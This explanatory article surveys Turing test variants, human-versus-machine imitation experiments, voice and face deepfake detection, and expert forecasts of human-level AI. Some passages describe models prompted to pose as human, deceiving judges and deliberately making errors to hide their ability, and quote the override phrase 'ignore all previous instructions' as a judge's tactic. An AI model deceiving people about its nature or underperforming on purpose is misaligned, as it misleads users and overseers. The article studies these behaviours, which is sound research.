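# How far away are machines indistinguishable from humans? Expert forecasts and the secrecy of industrial research

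## What it would mean for a machine to be indistinguishable from a human

A machine is indistinguishable from a human when a judge who compares it with a real person, under stated conditions, does no better than chance at telling which is which. The idea goes back to a comparison that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. People now use the phrase for anything from a chatbot that passes for a person for five minutes to an android with a mind. This is partly why forecasts of when such machines will arrive differ by a century or more.

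Discussions of when machines will be indistinguishable from humans involve two main claims. The first is that such machines are decades away, as many experts believe, or even further off, as some do. In IEEE Spectrum's collection of predictions, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, then chairman of Rethink Robotics, answered "well over 100 years". The second claim is that most of the relevant research now happens inside private companies, where outsiders can't watch it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that this makes it hard for outside observers and policymakers to tell how fast the field is moving, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish is not a neutral source, since his company had just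 let METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, examine its internal data and had then redacted a good deal of METR's report.

If both claims hold, experts outside the companies may be forecasting from the wrong starting point. How much that matters depends on what a machine has to do to count as indistinguishable from a human.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help, though the man can also type anything she types to prove herself. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

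In the usual modern form of the Turing test, the three-party test, a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine at the same time, then says which is the human. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. Turing himself used a slightly different criterion, comparing the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. Suppose interrogators correctly pick out the woman 60% of the time when a man plays against her. A machine that they identify 60% of the time has done as well as the man, even though the interrogators did better than chance.

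When judges see one candidate at a time, a judge who calls every candidate human will be right about every human, even if they can't tell humans from machines. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this by averaging the share of humans judged to be human and the share of machines judged to be machines. A judge who calls every candidate human scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.5, the same as expected from random guessing. A perfect judge scores 1.

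Turing proposed testing behaviour instead of asking whether machines think because he thought that defining "machine" and "think" by common usage would mean settling the matter by opinion poll, which he called absurd. The game gave him a question that an experiment could answer. It also separated intellectual from physical abilities. Typed messages hide looks and voice, so the machine loses nothing for lacking skin, just as a man loses nothing for being slower than an aeroplane.

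Turing gave a further reason in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to know that anyone thinks is to be that person. In practice people politely assume that others think, and when they doubt whether a student has understood something, they hold an oral examination. Turing imagined an examiner asking the sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if the machine could keep answering like this, Jefferson would have to stop calling it an easy contrivance.

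According to Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Turing was content with chess as a test until Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected during 1949. They dismissed chess as rule-bound and considered language the mark of thought, so Turing adopted conversation, a harder test. Gonçalves also says that Turing wanted ordinary people as judges because he expected experts to discount any behaviour whose mechanism they could explain.

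Gonçalves also argues that a machine engineered specifically to pass does not qualify, which would rule out chatbots built from scripted tricks. Turing gave this some support in a 1951 lecture, where he described rigging a machine's education to produce a preset result as cheating. But his 1950 paper also describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ban. Turing probably wanted the machine to be capable of real learning but tolerated some pretence.

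### Five different targets

The easiest test to pass is a short text conversation with an ordinary judge. Turing's own forecast assumed five minutes of questioning. Even in this kind of test, the result depends heavily on the conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that judges who only read finished conversations could barely tell older chatbots from people, while judges who asked the questions themselves always could.

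A text-based test is much harder to pass when the questioning is long or expert. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls the text version the "pen-pal" test, and Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, insists that it has to last a lifetime if need be. To him, fooling most people once proves nothing, because the machine may only have given the impression of having the capacity being tested. French, in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, goes further, arguing that under rigorous enough questioning, only something with an essentially human body and a human life behind it could pass. He considers this a flaw in the test, and compares it to testing people's strength by asking them to lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong, but nobody will, so the rock is useless for measuring strength.

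French's argument depends on how much a machine can learn from text about living in a body. People have written so much about toothache that a machine trained on it may answer questions about toothache well without having teeth. Gonçalves takes the success of language models as proof that a machine can master language from patterns of use alone. That success is good evidence that a machine can handle ordinary conversation, but weaker evidence that it could fool an interrogator who has weeks to prepare and knows which questions are likely to expose a machine.

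A machine could also be required to match humans in voice, face and body. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) proposed the total Turing test, in which the candidate must be able to do "everything that real people can do", in the world of objects and people, in a way that people can't tell from the real thing. The candidate therefore has to be a robot that can recognise a cup, pick it up and describe it, as well as talk about cups.

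Harnad's total test is about what a machine can do, and appearance hardly matters. Facial expression counts because it is something people do, but the shape of the face doesn't, so a robot with a tin head could pass. An android that went unnoticed on a bus would have a human likeness that Harnad doesn't require, and might have far less ability than he does. He ranks the total test above toy models of single skills and the pen-pal test, but below machines whose insides also work like ours and, at the highest level, machines built of the same molecules. He thinks the total test, the robot level, is the right one for a science of the mind because people judge each other every day without looking inside anyone's head.

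One of his reasons is much less convincing now. In 1991 he found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world without ever having dealt with the objects it mentioned, but language models have made that easy to imagine. His later example of a photograph enclosed with a letter is also weaker, now that many models accept images. But a pen-pal can also enclose an object, which a text program can do nothing with.

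Definitions based on performance at all human work don't need a judge. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to whole occupations. A machine could meet either standard without resembling a person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something looser, such as matching people across most cognitive work, which leaves out physical jobs like plumbing. Definitions of AGI vary by source. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes it as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks.

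The last target is an inner life, and Brooks's forecast of a hundred years applies to it. The magazine had asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, but Brooks changed the question and gave his date for machines recognisably as intelligent *and as conscious* as humans. His forecast is therefore compatible with expecting convincing chatbots next year.

No behavioural test can settle whether this target has been met because, as Harnad argues, the only way to be sure that a body has a mind is to be that body. The best-known argument against reading a mind into conversation comes from the philosopher John Searle. He imagines carrying out by hand the instructions of a program that passes the pen-pal test in Chinese. He would produce perfect replies without understanding them, so he concludes that running the program can't be what produces understanding. Defenders of machine minds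 reply that the whole system might understand even if the man inside does not. Harnad finds this far-fetched but logically possible. He also thinks that Searle's argument fails against a robot, because a person following rules on paper cannot stand in for its eyes and hands.

Harnad ends by asking you to imagine learning today that nine friends you have known for forty years are all man-made, some with synthetic insides and some with real flesh. Which would you strip of their civil rights? He expects the answer to be none. That is a reason to treat such machines as having minds, but it falls short of evidence that they do.

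Secrecy matters more for some of these targets than for others. A company can have an unreleased model that converses or works better than anything the public has seen, but it is much less likely to have privately solved the problem of other minds.

### A machine that gives itself away by being better

A hypothetical system handles insurance claims by text, settling them faster and more accurately than any human adjuster. When told to pose as a forty-year-old from Leeds, it fools strangers for five minutes. An experienced adjuster who questions it over a fortnight can tell it is a machine, because it recalls every clause of every policy and its performance never dips. It fails the total Turing test because it can't walk into a burnt kitchen and look behind the cooker, and it falls short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the same reason. None of this shows whether the system feels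 anything.

The adjuster caught the machine because it outperformed a human. Turing foresaw that an interrogator could set sums and unmask the machine by its "deadly accuracy", so he proposed that the machine make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

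Building human errors into a machine makes it a worse product, and an insurer would have no reason to pay for them. So a machine could be ready to take over a profession while any patient judge could still tell it from a human. The two can also differ where neither is better. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person and a program may both mislabel a picture, but in different ways. In their experiments, success at imitation bore little relation to scores on standard measures of performance.

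Turing admitted that his imitation game might be unfair to a machine that thinks differently from a person, and he called this objection very strong. He answered that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine plays the game well. A thinking machine may still fail the game, so a forecast of when machines will pass it cannot also serve as a forecast of when they will do all human work.

### What a date means

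A timeline is a forecast of when machines will reach a stated level of ability. Properly it is a probability for each year, although newspapers tend to print a single date. Here is an invented one for some well-defined event:

| By the end of | Probability that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2040 | 35% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2070 | 62% |
| 2100 | 70% |

The median is 2050, the year by which the event has even odds of having happened. A headline would give only that year and leave out the wide range around it. This forecaster sees a 10% chance of the event by 2030, and a 30% chance that it comes after 2100 or never. (One reason for quoting medians is that an average can't include "never".) "Decades away" is a fair summary of the table, but a government that has to prepare for the event might still care more about the 10% chance by 2030.

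Some forecasts give a conditional median, which assumes that the event happens within a stated period. In the table, the event has a 70% chance of happening by 2100. Half of that is 35%, which the forecast reaches in 2040, so 2040 is the median if the event happens by 2100. The same person can therefore truthfully answer "2050" or "2040", depending on whether the question makes that assumption.

### Measures of progress, and the two frontiers

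Most forecasters who want to calculate a date start by measuring machines' progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. A single benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities and stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the ECI includes 37 benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which Todd thinks probably draws on a larger set of internal tests. The ECI shows which models are ahead and by how much, but it doesn't define a score at which a model equals a person.

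METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled human needs to do a task. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. At a success rate of 80%, the same model's horizon can be far shorter, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports of one system. Both measures are more relevant to the work target than to imitation, because neither involves a judge trying to spot the machine.

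Whichever measure a forecaster picks, they must also decide which models to apply it to. The public frontier is the best ability that outsiders know of, and the internal frontier is the best that exists inside companies. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an example from August 2026, a system called Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use and described as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. The Indian Express reports that by November METR had also listed a Model 3 and a Model 4, which finished training in the months up to October.

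Once Anthropic had described Model 2, outsiders could take it into account, though they still couldn't test it themselves. Including internal models can change the apparent trend as well as the latest point on it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump in ability and an otherwise unchanged pace. He says that reading is no longer reasonable once the internal models are added.

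## How machines are tested against humans, and what they have passed

Anyone who can recruit volunteers and pay for access to a chatbot can run a Turing test, so outsiders can check imitation more easily than most abilities, though only in models that companies have released. In some published tests, judges identified the machine every time, while in others they picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Much of the variation comes from how the researchers set up the test.

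### A three-party test, step by step

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025) reports the best-known pass. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who earned course credit, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

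Unlike the human witnesses, the models were coached with a prompt. The shorter of the two prompts told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied facts a human witness would know, such as the pay for the study and recent news. The longer "persona" prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character after trying five prompts on seven models, and they kept the two models that did best.

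The interrogator sees a split screen with one chat on each side, and writes first in both. A message can have up to 300 characters, and nobody can send two in a row. The program delays the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that speed doesn't give the machine away. After five minutes at most, the interrogator says which witness is human, how sure they are and why. Games had a median of eight messages in a little over four minutes.

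A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, the rate should be near 50%. Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
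| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The test included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were trying, since a machine could win 50% of its games if they weren't. The interrogators found the human in 77% of their games against ELIZA. Some of those who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

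Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won half as often and, by the study's statistical tests, did no better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

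### What the 50% line can and can't show

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This is a lenient rule when there are few games, because a small sample can't rule out much. LLaMa's result with the undergraduates shows the problem. It won 49 of 108 games, or 45.4%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of games. Here the square root comes to 0.048, so the margin is about 9.4 percentage points and the interval runs from 36% to 55%. (The formula treats the games as independent, which is slightly generous, since each interrogator played four.)

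LLaMa counts as passing because the interval for its win rate includes 50%. The interval also includes 40%, a rate at which interrogators would correctly identify the human six times out of ten, so it is more accurate to say that LLaMa was not shown to fail. An experimenter would need about 385 games to estimate a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points.

GPT-4.5 with its persona won 111 of 147 games with the Prolific workers, or 76%, with an interval from 69% to 82%. These interrogators did much worse than chance at finding the human.

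Judges who are wrong three times out of four are detecting a real difference but misinterpreting it, which is a problem for the idea that the machine is indistinguishable from a human. If they learned to choose the less convincing witness as the human, they would identify GPT-4.5 correctly about three times out of four. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so a machine can be better than most at seeming human, just as it can be better than most at writing poetry. That's fair as long as judges haven't learned how to spot the machine. The judges in this study got no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't find out that their instincts were misleading them.

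### Easier versions of the test

For most of its history the Turing test was a contest for hobbyists. The American inventor Hugh Loebner set up an annual prize in 1991. At first, judges talked to one candidate at a time, on a single topic the candidate chose. The most humanlike program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. Silver, worth $25,000, was for convincing half the judges, and gold, worth $100,000, was for passing a version of the total test, which requires a body. The contest moved to the three-party format in 2004 and was last held in 2019, and no one ever won silver or gold.

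In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They took their pass mark from Turing's forecast that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, so a program only had to fool 30% of the judges. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that this is a misreading, because Turing was making a prediction there and had set out his criterion elsewhere. Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its bad English and gaps in its knowledge.

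Language models did better, at first under the easier two-party rules, where the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. In 2024 Jones and Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the real humans in the same experiment. Three-party tests were harder to pass, with judges identifying older language models more than 90% of the time.

The largest experiment of this kind was an online game in which over 1.5 million players held two-minute chats. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put 17 people and 19 language models into mixed group discussions, where everyone was both witness and judge. The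 models sometimes passed for human, although nobody in a group can question one participant for long.

### When judges catch the machine

Temtsin and colleagues argue that no earlier study had followed Turing's instructions faithfully, and they object most to the time limit. They let interrogators at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand question a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. These games excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had said that judges shouldn't be experts on machines. The researchers also ran his original comparison, in which a man pretends to be a woman.

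Interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is not significantly different from guessing. They identified the machine in 36 of 37.

The model and its prompt are likelier explanations for the interrogators' success than the extra time. Games against the machine averaged 14 minutes, far longer than the usual limit. But Temtsin and colleagues found no link between a game's length and whether the interrogator was right, and Jones and Bergen's models still did well in 15-minute games. GPT-4-Turbo was an older system, and it was prompted to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors. Formal language with frequent errors is unusual in online chat. The experiment tried only one prompt, so it is unclear how much this style hurt the machine's performance.

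Zhang and colleagues found a contrast between judges who read conversations and judges who ask the questions, using two separate experiments. In the main one, 1,126 judges looked at single answers from people or from 26 AI models, over 25,650 trials. There were six tasks: captioning a picture, naming its main colour, naming the objects in it, moving the eyes over it, associating words, and holding a conversation. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, judges scored 0.57 on captions and conversations and 0.53 on word associations. Averaging the published figures in the same way gives scores between 0.56 and 0.58 for the other three tasks.

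Then they built a phone app for a live three-party game against GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges per game. The judges were right every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. In the live game, judges could ask about family or age and follow up on strange answers. The model also sometimes wrote that it was an AI program, and it didn't match the uneven speed of people typing on phones. A better prompt and a better model can prevent the model from identifying itself, but judges would still be free to choose their next question.

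### Objections, and how the testers answer them

Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games partly answer critics who often say that a five-minute chat is too short to prove much. In a Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and their games ran from 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of the 36 participants who completed a game in May 2026, 17 gave the right final verdict, 16 gave the wrong one, and three were undecided.

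This is a weak pass because there were only 36 games. The confidence interval includes the possibility that judges are right about two times in three. The format was also easier for the model than a live chat, because the judge asked both witnesses one question at a time and saw their answers together. The researchers told the model to match the length of the human's answer. Jones and Bergen think that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding.

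The Finnish study does more to answer the complaint that if a model passes only after a researcher has written it a character, some of the credit belongs to the researcher. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human participants got, and had it write its own prompt. They changed only the instruction about length. The model worked out for itself how to seem human, an ability Bergen had found lacking in the earlier models.

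Judges in these studies are also untrained, and they often choose poor strategies. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions with lines such as "ignore all previous instructions" were the most accurate. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, probably because models are trained on so much writing about them. The Finnish judges relied heavily on language, taking colloquial spelling or a missing comma as the mark of a person, and were wrong more often than right when they judged on such grounds. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

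Jones and Bergen reply that knowing about language models or using chatbots often made no consistent difference to accuracy. But those comparisons were among people who had never practised the game. Jones and Bergen agree that nobody has established whether experts, or people who play for money and get feedback, could learn to win.

Software can do better than the average human judge at telling machines from humans, which suggests that there are detectable differences to learn. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read pairs of dialogues and picked the one between two humans about 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues earlier found that simple classifiers beat people at spotting machine answers in most of their tasks, although the classifiers had trained on labelled examples and the people had not. Untrained people in a hurry could not distinguish the machines in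 these studies from humans, which is a narrower finding than the headlines suggested.

Another objection is that the test rewards lying. A human witness can win honestly, but a machine has to claim a body and a past it doesn't have. It also has to hide what it knows, because not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness in Jones and Bergen's games was human. Jones agrees that the test is "a game about lying for the models", but thinks the ability to deceive is worth measuring because swindlers will use it. Failing the test still doesn't show that a model is less capable, since a company may have trained it to admit to being an AI whenever anyone asks.

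The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a flawless performance wouldn't prove intelligence. There are a finite number of possible conversations of a limited length, so a machine could in principle pass without thinking, by looking up sensible replies stored in a table. Suppose an interrogator has only 1,000 plausible things to type at each turn. A typical five-minute game has four turns, so the table would need about 1,000⁴ entries, or a trillion, which a data centre could hold. The fifteen-minute version has eleven turns and would need about 10³³ entries, more than any computer could store.

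The size of the table means that no real machine passes long tests this way, but it doesn't refute Block, who was making a point about what behaviour can prove. Segersven and Henttonen add that objections of this kind underestimate how much competence it takes to talk fluently as a member of a community. In an earlier test among rock climbers, for example, the model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

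The computer scientist Hector Levesque complained that free conversation lets a program rely on tricks such as jokes and changes of subject. Eugene Goostman's invented childhood is a good example. Temtsin and colleagues see a strong resemblance between it and the slangy, careless young person whom Jones and Bergen had GPT-4 play in 2024. Levesque preferred questions that a program can't dodge with a joke, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".

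Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone can't win a three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is answering the same interrogator. ELIZA, which relies entirely on tricks, lost most of its games. But many judges decided by style, and a well-chosen style can beat a human who hasn't thought about style. Jones and Bergen concede that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them, too, to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The persona may well explain much of the gap between 50% and 73%. It seems less likely to explain the rest of the model's success, since the model still had to answer whatever a stranger chose to ask for five or fifteen minutes.

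### Two stricter tests

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from most to least human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

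These rules address the complaint about short talks and make the questioning much harder to pass, but with only three judges, a machine could still meet the first requirement by luck. If it has a 30% chance of fooling any one judge, and the judges decide independently, its chance of fooling at least two of the three is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely. None of the experiments described above meets the terms, and the bet remains open until the end of 2029.

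A test can also be harder for a machine when the judges know the person it is imitating. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that author's private messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted for up to ten minutes with the real author and the system together, and picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In a second version, the system competed against the author's friends, who were also pretending to be the author, and won 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance. Judges who were guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time.

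The rules also helped the machine. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the organisers disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions. A question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have exposed the machine in most games. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a separate project in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person. Its imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

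### Voices

A short recording of a cloned voice now fools people much of the time. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls the recent gain in naturalness a step change. Measurements of how well people spot clones vary widely. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies put accuracy between 60% and 80%. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers were right 73% of the time.

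In 2025, Barrington and colleagues tested listeners on voice clones of more than 200 speakers. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and could tell whether a recording was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Clones are therefore already better at matching a particular person's voice than at avoiding detection, though people who hear one on the telephone have no reason to ask whether it is AI-generated.

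In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and their average accuracy at telling AI voices from human ones was below chance. They listened for hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, which newer systems can imitate, and they often mistook the human recordings for AI. Even so, artificial voices haven't been judged human more often than real ones, as GPT-4.5 was when compared with real witnesses. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for that effect in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* and didn't find it.

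Machines do much worse in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and played the dialogues to 397 judges in an online game. Judges took the real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They took the machines for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system.

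The systems scored close to people on logic and on remembering the conversation, but the way they spoke gave them away. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. Dialogues that a speech synthesiser read from a script fooled more judges than most of the live systems did, so sounding natural is only part of the difficulty.

Li and colleagues made the test easier for the machines in one respect. They evened out the pauses between speakers and removed many human dialogues with interruptions, because many of the systems couldn't interrupt. But the judgments date from no later than September 2025, and newer systems may have closed some of the gap. The judges most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in text, perhaps because regular users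 learn how speech systems sound, whereas a persona prompt hides the writing style they would recognize.

### Faces, video and bodies

Still pictures of faces are the clearest case of machines passing. In research on AI-generated faces, people judged artificial faces to be human more often than photographs of real ones. Lavan and colleagues took the idea of "hyperrealism" from this research. GPT-4.5's 73% fits the same pattern, but faces reached it sooner, probably because a still face doesn't have to move or answer anyone, and its maker can discard the bad attempts and publish a good one.

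The maker of a recorded video can also choose the best of several attempts, but more can go wrong than in a sound recording. The lips have to match the sound, and hands and objects have to keep their shape from one moment to the next. In a live video call, the maker can't choose the best attempt. The caller can ask the face to turn sideways or pick up a cup, and a system that has to respond at once must also deal with the problems of timing and tone that gave away the voices in Li and colleagues' study.

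Robots are furthest from passing. A machine that met Harnad's total test would have to do all this with a physical body in front of the judge, and in 2025 Temtsin and colleagues knew of no technology that could. Looking human for a moment is much easier. In the mid-2000s the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro showed people a seated android, which was unable to stand, for two seconds. Most didn't notice it was a machine, provided it made the small restless movements of a person sitting still.

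## What experts say when asked for a date

Turing tests measure what a machine can do when tested, so a date for something machines can't do yet has to come from a forecast. The best-known forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. In the latest survey by AI Impacts, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labour, which sounds much the same, by 2098.

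Neither date is a forecast for Turing's game or for Harnad's total test. The AI Impacts question closest to imitation is about writing new songs that nobody could distinguish from real ones by an artist such as Taylor Swift. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought this would probably be feasible within ten years. When people argue that human-like machines are decades away, the later dates they quote are forecasts for machines doing all human work.

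### How a survey produces a year

AI Impacts surveys people by email who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts invited researchers from two conferences in 2022, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. Researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Each person gets only some of the questions, to keep the survey short. Of the 2,778 participants in 2023, 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labour.

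Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, so that they can read off a probability for every year. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

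F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the probability that the event happens within t years. The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With k = 1 and θ = 30, for example, the curve reaches 10% after about 3 years, 50% after 21 and 90% after 69. This curve would fit a respondent who thinks HLMI could come very soon but might well take most of a lifetime.

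Finally, the analysts average everyone's curves year by year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Here is an invented survey with three respondents:

| Respondent | Year of even odds | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 85% |
| B | 2045 | 60% |
| C | 2150 | 5% |

The average chance by 2050 is (85 + 60 + 5)/3 = 50%, so the group's date is 2050. People usually call this the median because it is the median of the averaged curve, but the middle respondent's date is 2045. Averaging the three dates would give 2077 and would give C far too much influence. If C changed 2150 to 2500, the average date would move more than a century later, while the averaged curve would hardly change before 2050.

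These choices affect published dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, lists a median answer of 100 years, or 2116, among people asked when full automation of labour would reach a 50% chance. Averaging the curves from both kinds of question in that survey gave 2136.

A gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so the method can't represent a belief that the event may never happen. The curve also extends beyond the answers people gave. Respondents asked about fixed years usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years ahead, which in 2023 meant 2073. The 2023 date for full automation of labour is 2116, and for those respondents the probabilities after 2073 depend only on the shape of the curve.

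### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast dates below for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The dates for earlier surveys come from Grace and colleagues.

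| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey, which makes no difference to the trend.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38, mainly because time had passed. Over the next 15 months or so, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier. By December 2024, the expected wait had fallen to 18 years.

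AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so new wording can't explain the drop. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the change in HLMI dates from 2022 to 2023 had a p-value of 0.0001, so a difference this large would be very rare if opinion had stayed the same. But AI Impacts invites a new set of recent authors each time, so some of the change may come from who was publishing.

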